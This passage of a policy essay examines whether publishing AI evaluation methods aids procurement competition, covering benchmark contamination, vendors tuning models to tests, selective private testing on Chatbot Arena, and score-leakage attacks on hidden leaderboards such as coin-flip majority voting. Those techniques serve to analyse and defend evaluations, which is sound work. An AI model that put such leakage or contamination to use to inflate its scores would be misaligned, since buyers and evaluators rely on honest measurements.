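The grades were also results rather than methods. The county had already changed its scoring method in July 1997, when inspectors began deducting fixed numbers of points, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, instead of relying partly on their overall impression. The switch raised scores by about eight points, nearly twice as much as compulsory cards did later, though Jin and Leslie presume that hygiene did not change at all. Someone who compared the two sets of scores without knowing about the new method would have seen what looked like a large improvement in hygiene.

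Leslie doubted that the approach would work everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a standard rating of health insurers would mean different things to different customers, since some want the lowest price and others want the best care at any cost. Government agencies differ in the same way. A tax office may want accuracy above all, while a small agency that needs help drafting letters may prefer something cheap.

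In health care, publishing results did some harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and later each surgeon's, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. *Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The study measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

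Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who comes in with a heart attack, so the researchers looked at both bypass patients and heart attack patients. By their measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such change. Surgeons were turning away difficult cases. The adjustment for illness did not prevent this, because doctors know more about a patient than the records show.

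The report cards also did some good, since more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Overall, though, the sicker patients did worse. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. Earlier research had credited the report cards with saving lives, but it covered only people who had bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues also found fewer deaths among bypass patients, which they attributed to the selection of healthier patients. Their data cover at most the first four years, so they could not rule out that hospitals improved later or that the weakest surgeons eventually stopped operating.

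An AI vendor can choose which benchmarks to report, although it cannot drop the hard questions from a fixed benchmark the way a surgeon can refuse a risky patient. Many of the benchmarks that developers highlight appear in no rival's announcements. Publishing each test's method does not solve this problem, so someone other than the vendor has to choose the tests.

Crash tests work that way, and there is stronger evidence that they improved products. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that American insurers founded, announced its rating programme before it began to rate cars in 1995. According to *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives* (2014), manufacturers redesigned unusually many models that year, which suggests that they were preparing for the test. Among models from before 1995, newer designs did no better than older ones, but results improved steadily after that.

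The same study checked whether real crashes had become less deadly, using records of accidents from 1991 to 2011 that killed at least one driver. Manufacturers could time a redesign to suit the test, so the analysis used the year each model was due for one on its usual cycle. It controlled for factors such as car weight, airbags, seat belts and drunk driving. Death rates showed no trend among designs from before 1995 but fell among later ones. The tests appeared to have reduced driver deaths in head-on collisions by 10 per cent, which was about a fifth of the total decline and worth over $500 per vehicle.

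*Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022) also used the year of redesign but estimated a much larger benefit of at least $3,000 per vehicle, or 1,650 fewer deaths a year. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but both analyses found a benefit. Consistent with this, IIHS's *Who we are* reports that about half of cars at first did marginally or poorly in the original test, and that virtually all have earned a good rating since the 2013 model year.

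Car buyers seem to respond to a safety award more than to the test results behind it. IIHS gives a "top safety pick" award based on eight tests and changes the required results from year to year, so a car can gain or lose the award without any change in its safety. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses these changes to study car sales in Texas, and finds that among cars with the same test results, the award increased demand for a model by about 11 per cent. Some of this increase may have come from extra advertising by manufacturers and dealers.

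Car makers need to know the method to design for it, while most customers just look at the award. If AI is similar, publishing methods will promote competition mainly through developers and expert reviewers, and busy purchasing offices will still want a simple result. Whoever sets the threshold for that result will then have considerable power over sales.

### Shared technical tests

Organisers of technical contests often publish the method, the results and a large amount of free data together, which makes it hard to say what caused any improvement.

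NIST's face recognition test, the model for Anthropic's proposed testbed, comes closest to separating them, because NIST publishes the procedure and the results but keeps the photographs secret. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) evaluated 127 algorithms from 39 developers. The best failed to find the right person in about 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. At least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013.

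These figures suggest a competitive field in which more than one company had a good product, but they do not show that the test created that competition. The NIST researchers attributed the gains to neural networks, which were transforming every kind of image recognition at the time. Free test data cannot explain the gains, because the photographs were secret. The test probably made it easier for little-known developers to prove they had caught up, since they could get an official result without a famous customer.

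For NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the data mattered more. Since 1992 NIST has given researchers collections of documents, sets of queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. A single research group could hardly afford to produce these itself. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimated that TREC accounted for about a third of an improvement of more than 200 per cent in web search between 1999 and 2009, and that every dollar NIST and its partners spent brought American researchers in companies and universities $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The estimates depend heavily on what people in the field said about TREC's value to them, and nobody can observe how search would have developed without it.

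TREC also suggests that innovation can increase without competition increasing. Google came to dominate web search during the decade for which Rowe and colleagues found these gains. A shared test may have made every search engine better without giving the smaller ones the users, advertisers or computing power to keep up.

In a submission to the White House, the ARC Prize Foundation credited the ImageNet challenge with revolutionary advances in computer vision and attributed them to "clear evaluation protocols". Contestants' systems had five guesses to name what was in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reports that the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014. The number of teams rose from 24 in 2013 to 36 in 2014.

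But the organisers also gave everyone about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. The breakthrough came in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto trained a large neural network on them. The published rules let other researchers see at once how far ahead the network was, and the free photographs made it possible to build. A government that published only its method could not expect the same result. The new teams were contestants, many of them from universities, so their number is weak evidence of how many firms were selling products.

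MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, is the most open of the four. Its organisers publish the rules, sample code and each company's results. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote that MLPerf had "propelled rapid efficiency gains". *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson et al., 2020) reported that the fastest 16-chip systems became about 1.3 times faster on average between the first two rounds, which were roughly six months apart. But chips and software were improving anyway, and there is no comparison group of manufacturers without a benchmark.

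MLPerf has not made the chip market competitive. About five years after it began, Nvidia still had 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, according to Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*. Nvidia's share might have been even higher without the benchmark. But a rival that proves its chip is fast still has to get it manufactured, and Eyre notes that one company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips.

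Few of these cases provide direct evidence about entry or prices:

| Case | What became public | New sellers | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Results | No evidence | Higher scores, but doubtful effect on illness | No data for individual restaurants |
| Hospital report cards | Results | No evidence | Worse outcomes for sicker patients | Higher hospital spending in the main comparison |
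| Crash tests | Test programme in advance, then results | No evidence | Safer cars | No clear evidence |
| Face recognition | Method and results | 39 developers by 2018, but no comparison without the test | Far fewer errors | No evidence |
| TREC | Method, results and data | No evidence | Better search | No evidence |
| ImageNet | Method, results and training data | More contest teams | Far fewer errors | No evidence |
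| MLPerf | Method, code and results | One firm still dominant in chip design | Faster systems | No evidence |

### Whether newcomers gain

An established firm already has a reputation, so proof of quality should be worth more to an unknown one. Dranove and Jin cite the conventional wisdom that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese car makers in the United States in the 1970s. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 as an electrical testing bureau, likewise gave makers of safe equipment a way to distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Neither example isolates the effect of the test. The Japanese companies, for instance, were already large manufacturers at home.

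Established firms still have advantages once a test is public. They can spread the cost of preparing for it over more customers, and some have tuned their models to do well on AI leaderboards. A start-up may be unable to afford a published method that requires thousands of runs or expensive human graders, even if it understands the method. An agency could remove much of this disadvantage by running the test itself at no charge to bidders.

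A good score also doesn't remove obstacles that have little to do with quality. Eyre writes that three companies dominate cloud computing and charge customers to move their data elsewhere. A start-up might prove that its chatbot is the best for a benefits office and still lose the contract because a competitor stores the office's data. Even if it wins, it may have to rent computing power from one of those three companies, which would then receive part of the government's money. Eyre proposes other remedies, such as banning the charges for moving data and requiring agencies to use several cloud providers.

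## How publication can distort the test or weaken competition

Publishing a test can lead developers to pursue the score instead of quality. A few developers may also get better access to the test than their rivals. Firms may stop inventing tests because competitors can copy them, and sellers may use what they learn about each other to compete less. High cloud costs can prevent a published test from helping newcomers, but they do not make the test itself harmful.

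### Competing for the score

Suppose a university posts all 200 questions from the benefits-office benchmark online, with the answers. Developers train language models on text from the web, so they may unintentionally include the questions in the next round of training. A model can then repeat an answer instead of working it out. This problem, called contamination, raises the score without making the software more useful to a caseworker.

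A developer that removes every test item from its training data can still tune its model to the benchmark. It might write thousands of similar questions for training, or keep whichever training techniques raise the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and that repeatedly choosing techniques by their benchmark results has much the same effect. Tuning is the more direct objection to publishing methods, because a developer can do it knowing only the evaluation method, while contamination requires the test items.

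*CoEval* (2026) includes an experiment on how badly memorisation can mislead a buyer. The researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. The small model scored 100 per cent on those questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 84.5 per cent. On 100 new questions about the same subject, the small model scored 74 per cent and GPT-4o mini scored 81 per cent. The new questions were somewhat harder, since a copy of the small model without the extra training also scored about 10 points lower on them. Memorisation therefore accounts for about 16 of the 26 points that the trained copy lost.

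That was a deliberate demonstration. To measure what happens in practice, researchers write new questions that closely match an old test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, commissioned 1,205 problems to match GSM8k, a popular public benchmark, and kept them secret. People who tried to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder.

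Even so, the worst models did 8 per cent worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Mistral's largest model showed no sign of overfitting, though its smaller ones did, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the answers.

Those models are now out of date, and evidence from late 2026 is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Kimi scored higher than DeepSeek on both versions.

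Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to have information about some of the rules in another benchmark's hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, it mentioned grading rules that were not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. However, an AI judge counted these cases, and a capable model can sometimes guess a sensible rule without having seen it.

The same paper has more direct evidence about base models, which developers train further to make the assistants that customers use. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in one case copied the misspelling "examble".

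Leaked items changed the ranking. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every item ERNIE had reproduced as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. The same adjustment lowered the score of DeepSeek's base model by only 1.5 points. It probably penalises ERNIE too much, since ERNIE might have solved some of those problems without having seen them, but nobody can tell which ones.

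Contamination can also end a test's useful life. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real software problems that the company had released in August 2024. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after 18 months and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

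Inflated scores do not always change how models rank, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. The public and private question sets in *GIM* (2026) ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97. The public questions were presumably too new for many of these models to have trained on them, so the result may not last.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for gaming across the whole field by comparing models' estimated ability on nine benchmarks that large developers had reported with their estimated ability on ten that those developers had not. Estimated ability was higher on the reported benchmarks by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. However, 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the study counted a benchmark as a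 target for gaming even if only one developer had reported it once.

An average can also hide differences between companies. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, OpenAI's models scored about 8 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. The gap was about 5 points for Google's and Anthropic's models, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower on the public tasks. The researchers caution that this does not prove contamination, since they had few models from each developer. If the differences are real, they are large enough to mislead a buyer choosing between similar products.

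Repeating a test by its published method will not reveal contamination, because the rerun uses the same questions. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on Gemini 2.5 Pro and got 84.8 per cent, close to Google's figure of 86.4. This supports Google's reported result but does not show whether the model had already seen the questions.

Some economic theory supports hiding part of the method. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues review models in which people know how an evaluator will reward them and put their effort into whatever earns the most reward. If the benefits office announces that accuracy will count for 90 per cent of the score and clear writing for 10, vendors will neglect the writing. If the office instead says it will choose at random between that weighting and its reverse, a cautious vendor will work on both accuracy and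 writing.

Hiding the weights helps only under certain conditions, such as when vendors dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the office does. It also makes it harder for a vendor to improve what the office wants most. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the case for secrecy depends on whether developers respond to a known test by gaming it or by improving.

### Unequal access to the test

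Chatbot Arena tried to avoid contamination by using fresh questions from the public. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. Chatbot Arena's operators published the ranking software, and the leaderboard became very influential.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, the start-up Reka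 tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if every version is equally good. Suppose a developer enters *N* versions of equal quality. Each version's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the standard error. The chance that one error is less than *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*), so the chance that all of them are is Φ(*x*)^*N*. With ten versions, this chance falls to one half at *x* = 1.50, so the best score is as likely as not to be at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average gain is

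*s* × ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of *x*. For *N* = 10 this comes to 1.54*s*.

Cohere entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 per cent margins, a rough estimate of the standard error, *s*, is 11 points.

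| Equally good versions tested | Average gain in standard errors | Average gain in points if *s* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A gain of 17 points can matter. That was the gap between Cohere's identical copies, and four other models ranked between them.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced bigger gains. In one passage they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, and in another at 50 points for 20. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance alone would explain if Cohere's margins are typical.

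The operators, now called Arena, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink as new votes came in. A gain due to luck does shrink this way. If a model's score combines 3,000 votes from before its release with 3,000 from afterwards, about half the original gain remains. With 27,000 new votes, a tenth remains.

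Arena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This is partly true when the versions differ. If their real quality varies as much as the random errors do, the best of ten will score about 2.2 standard errors above average, and half of that lead will be genuine, though only in the sense that Arena's voters like the model more. Meta's leaderboard entry was a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, that Meta should have made this clearer.

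Private tests also gave companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the requests that visitors typed. To measure how much such data helped, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. Without any Arena data, the model beat a Meta model in 23.5 per cent of comparisons on Arena-style questions. With 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9, so the training had mainly improved its answers to Arena-style questions.

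Arena pointed out that this experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not its live voters. It also denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Large companies simply had more models to test. But this policy helps a start-up less if it can afford to build only one version. Willison complained that Arena had not addressed the main problem, which was that companies had an incentive to enter dozens of versions and conceal the failures.

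LMArena changed some of its rules in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), which took effect within weeks of the paper. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July 2025, all the votes behind the leaderboard.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But developers may still test several versions, with no stated limit, and only they see the private test results. Arena no longer promises to share every vote and now says it releases "a fraction of the data". The same is true of a later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena has therefore not adopted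 two of the main reforms Singh and colleagues wanted, a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit such as three versions per provider.

Publishing the ranking software did not cause any of this. Outsiders could check how Arena turned votes into scores but could not see how many versions a company had tried. Fuller publication would have made the contest fairer. Disclosing conflicts of interest would also make competition fairer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Funding alone does not prove that a company had an advantage, but buyers and competitors should be able to take it into account.

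### Copying a rival's tests

A good test can be expensive to develop, and a firm has less reason to pay for one if rivals may copy it as soon as it is ready. This is the usual argument for trade secrets, and vendors have also used it against government demands for disclosure.

Suppose a vendor could spend $2 million developing a test that finds mistakes in benefits letters that existing tests miss. If it kept the method secret, it could fix those mistakes while its rivals could not, and earn an extra $3 million, for a profit of $1 million. If it had to publish the method, rivals would soon fix the same mistakes, and its extra earnings might fall to $1.5 million. It would then lose $500,000, so it would not develop the test, and the mistakes would stay in every vendor's products.

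But if the vendor would still earn $2.5 million after publication, perhaps because it had a year's head start, it would develop the test anyway. Publication would then save four rivals from spending $2 million each on the same work. The argument for secrecy therefore depends on how much of the benefit the inventor keeps after others copy the method, which varies by method.

The trade-secret argument is also much weaker against requiring the basic reporting that most developers neglect than against requiring them to publish all their internal tests. The prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule behind an advertised score usually reveal little of commercial value, but a new technique for finding hidden faults might reveal a lot.

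There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure has reduced spending on AI tests, but companies publish many tests voluntarily. In Baack and colleagues' collection of benchmarks from 2025 announcements, 43.9 per cent of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in academia. Among benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share of authors was 49.3 per cent. OpenAI paid for experts to review 1,699 problems three times each for SWE-bench Verified, then released the benchmark for free, and rivals used it to advertise their own models.

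These figures cannot show how many tests companies keep secret or decide not to develop. A company may also publish a benchmark for its own reasons, such as drawing attention to something its model does well. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies will invest in tests only if they can keep them private.

The gains from sharing are easier to see, since shared results spare a small agency or start-up the expense of running the tests itself. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the rest, even with free access to some companies' models. The paper adds that shared tools and facilities have helped to make testing more thorough in other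 fields.

Sharing tests also helps people find errors in them. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it had five engineers review each suspicious task, and they found some tests that rejected correct solutions and others that accepted incomplete ones. A vendor that had kept a test like that private might have spent months improving its product in the wrong direction.

### Coordination between sellers

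Publishing information about sellers can help them to keep prices high. Suppose three firms have an unspoken understanding to charge a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit until they notice, after which they all cut their prices and nobody makes a profit. Let each firm value a dollar of profit in the next period at a fraction *δ* of a dollar today, and suppose the others take *k* periods to notice. With *n* firms, keeping to the understanding pays if

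1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ*^*k*.

With three firms and *δ* = 0.9, the understanding holds if rivals notice a price cut within three periods but collapses if they take four. Regular publication of prices lets them notice at once, so it can preserve an understanding that secret price cuts would have ended.

In 1993 the Danish competition authority, hoping to encourage competition, began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*, found that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They concluded that neither a stronger economy nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and thought that publication had probably weakened price competition.

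This is only one case, and concrete firms can coordinate unusually easily. One firm's concrete of a given grade is much like another's, and because concrete sets quickly, customers can only buy from a few local plants. Still, the case shows that a government can raise prices by publishing information, even when it means well.

The Danish firms could see each other's discounts and respond to them, but a vendor that learns a rival's test method, such as how many attempts it allowed on a benchmark, still does not know what the rival charges. Vendors might instead agree to hold back on quality, and published results would help them to catch anyone who broke the agreement. But such an agreement would be difficult to maintain when new models appear every few months and a late entrant can take customers from all of them. Scores on coding benchmarks have risen rapidly, and even if some of the rise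 is due to tuning, it gives no sign that developers are holding back.

Publication could still help sellers to coordinate indirectly. Sellers may all aim for the pass mark and not try to exceed it. With a common test, buyers may also come to see all products above the mark as interchangeable, like concrete of a given grade. This usually makes price competition fiercer, but if there are only a few sellers, it also makes it easier for them to reach an understanding on prices. Rivals who meet to write a shared test could discuss prices too, though organisers can reduce that risk by opening membership and publishing minutes.

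### When the harm outweighs the benefit

Inflated scores do the most harm when products are close and some vendors have tuned more than others. Suppose Alder scores 85 and Birch scores 82. If memorisation accounts for five points of each score, Alder is still the better product. If it accounts for eight of Alder's points and two of Birch's, their true scores are 77 and 80, and the benefits office would choose the wrong one. Even equal inflation can lift a product over a fixed pass mark that it should miss. With five extra points each, both products would clear a mark of 80, although Birch's true score is 77. The risk grows as a test gets older and more contracts depend on it.

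The harm from private attempts outweighs the benefits of comparison when only some sellers can make many attempts, the products' scores differ by no more than one or two standard errors, and the published score rests largely on the same results the seller used to choose its entry. A buyer can remove the effect of luck by running a new test on the released product, though the seller may still have tuned the product to that kind of test.

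Copying is a serious problem only if the method itself is the valuable discovery, its inventor cannot recover the cost of developing it another way, and no public body would pay for the work. If NIST develops a test with public money, publishing it takes nothing from a private inventor.

Coordination would be the bigger danger only if there were few sellers with similar products, newcomers found it hard to enter, and rivals quickly learned each other's prices. An agency can publish its test method without publishing the prices in losing bids, and in a market with only three or four suppliers it has good reason to keep those prices confidential.

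## Publishing the method while holding back the test items

An evaluator can publish what a test measures and how answers are scored while keeping the questions secret. In school examinations, for example, pupils can read the syllabus, the marking scheme and old papers, but not the paper they are about to sit. Holding back only the questions preserves much of the case that publishing AI evaluation methods promotes competition, because a newcomer can still find out what buyers want. It also prevents contamination for as long as the questions stay hidden, but developers can still tune their models to the published method.

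### Ways to protect the questions

Suppose the benefits office has written 1,000 questions. It could publish 200 for practice, with answers, and keep the other 800 as held-out items that no developer sees. Vendors could then check that their software handles the format, and outsiders could judge whether the questions are sensible. Comparing scores on the two sets would also help the office spot contamination or tuning.

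The office could also rotate its items, using 200 each year and publishing them afterwards. Anyone could then look for mistakes in the old items. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a higher score might not mean a better product. The office could correct for this by running one unchanged product on both sets.

Limits on submissions help too. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) described how Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, protected its results. Kaggle limited how often a team could resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported scores. It also split the hidden answers into two parts, using one for the leaderboard during the contest and the other to rank the teams after entries closed.

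Finally, someone has to run the model on the questions. If the vendor gives its model to a test operator, the model could be stolen. If the operator sends the questions to a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor could record them. A contract can forbid this, but the operator may have no way to check. Vendors and buyers also need an operator with no stake in the result, which is why OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath mattered.

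### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

Hidden answers can leak through the scores alone. This is clearest in the type of contest that Blum and Hardt studied, where everyone can read the questions and only the answers are secret. Suppose each of 200 questions has the answer A, B or C, and a vendor receives an exact score for every answer sheet it submits. It first answers A to everything, then changes question 1 to B. If the score rises by half a percentage point, the answer is B. If the score falls, the answer is A, and if it stays the same, the answer is C. By repeating this for each question, the vendor learns every answer after 201 submissions.

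Rounding scores to whole points would often hide a single change, but it would barely weaken a cruder attack. Suppose the 200 questions need only a yes or no, and the vendor submits 200 sheets of coin flips. By luck, about half of them score above 50 per cent. The vendor reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, so that they score above it too, and then answers each question with the majority view of all the sheets. With *k* sheets and *n* questions, the combined sheet should get a score of about

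Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 200 sheets and 200 questions this comes to 79 per cent. On new questions the same procedure, without any feedback, would get 50.

Hiding the questions stops a vendor from editing its answers one by one, but the vendor can still keep whichever changes to its model raise the score. Some of those gains come from luck, and they accumulate because each version builds on the last.

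### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less. Their Ladder mechanism works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as five points.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately on the hidden items.
3. If it is the entrant's first submission, or beats the entrant's last released score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the margin and releases it.
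4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the last released score.

Suppose a vendor submits six versions of its product to a test with a five-point margin:

| Version | Private score | Score it must exceed | Released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | None | 80 |
| 2 | 81 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 84 | 85 | 80 |
| 4 | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| 6 | 91 | 90 | 90 |

The vendor cannot tell that version 3 was better than version 2, or version 5 worse than version 4. Changing one answer at a time no longer works, because a half-point difference is much smaller than the margin. The coin-flip attack also fails, because nearly all the sheets would get the same reply.

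The Ladder works because a score out of 100 can rise by five points at most 20 times, so a vendor learns something new on only about 20 occasions, however many versions it submits. Blum and Hardt used this limit to prove that with *k* submissions and *n* hidden items, the largest error in the released scores is at most of the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). With Kaggle's method, the worst-case error grows with √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by 10 but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also showed that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/2).

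For tests of realistic size, the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 items, 100 submissions and a five-point margin, the theorem puts the released score within about 15 points of the best version's true score, with 95 per cent confidence. With 200 items, the guarantee is useless. But the theorem allows for the cleverest possible attacker, and the mechanism did much better in experiments. Under a deliberate attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On real entries from a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, the two methods' leaderboards showed no statistically significant differences.

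An entrant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items the organiser needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggested a stricter version that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

Buyers would lose detail, since a five-point margin can hide the difference between 82 and 85, which might decide a contract. Blum and Hardt also offer a version with no fixed margin, which releases a score when the improvement is statistically significant. Small real gains would still go unreported. An agency could use the Ladder while vendors are developing their products, then test the finalists once on fresh items and publish the exact scores.

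### Three hidden tests in use

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites organisations to take part in two ways. Data providers supply unpublished data and a task, and find out how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and see how they compare with others. A company that did both would have seen some of the test items, so NIST will have to keep the roles apart.

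NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all of which combine text and images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variations in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials in which a model looks for emergencies in public safety imagery. NIST scores the third test with a detection cost function, which usually gives one weight to missed events and another to false alarms. A developer that knows the weights can decide, without seeing any of the test images, how readily its model should report an emergency.

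NIST names the measure for each test and provides a test plan, but keeps the data secret. It plans to publish every eligible model's scores with their uncertainty, and to name the organisations that submitted the models. It promises in its *FAQs* to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government material. Neither the road map nor the *FAQs* mentions a fee, so NIST appears to pay for the testing. They also set no limit on resubmissions, although participants must sign a separate agreement and NIST will test models only as capacity allows. A limit would matter most for the quantum dot test, which has the fewest items.

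AITE began with results from one example model, so it is too early to know whether AITE will help newcomers. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

For ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles from 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation published 1,000 training puzzles and 120 practice ones, and withheld two further sets of 120. It used the first, "semi-private" set to test commercial models on their makers' servers, and accepted that those puzzles might leak. It reserved the second for the final ranking in a Kaggle contest, in which programs ran without internet access. Entry was free and Kaggle supplied the computing time, so a small team could compete without paying for the test. Teams had to publish their code to win a prize, which let others learn from the winners.

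MLCommons was more secretive about scoring. Its December 2024 safety benchmark, AILuminate, tested chatbots with more than 24,000 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons published the hazard categories, the grading scale, the grades and a sample of 1,200 prompts. It withheld from developers the remaining prompts and the AI model that judged the replies. Keeping the judge secret makes it harder to fool, but also prevents vendors from checking whether it grades their products fairly. MLCommons gets much of its money from members' fees, and some members develop models that it has graded.

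### When the criteria are secret too

The White House has been much more secretive about its tests of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a classified process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and the government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

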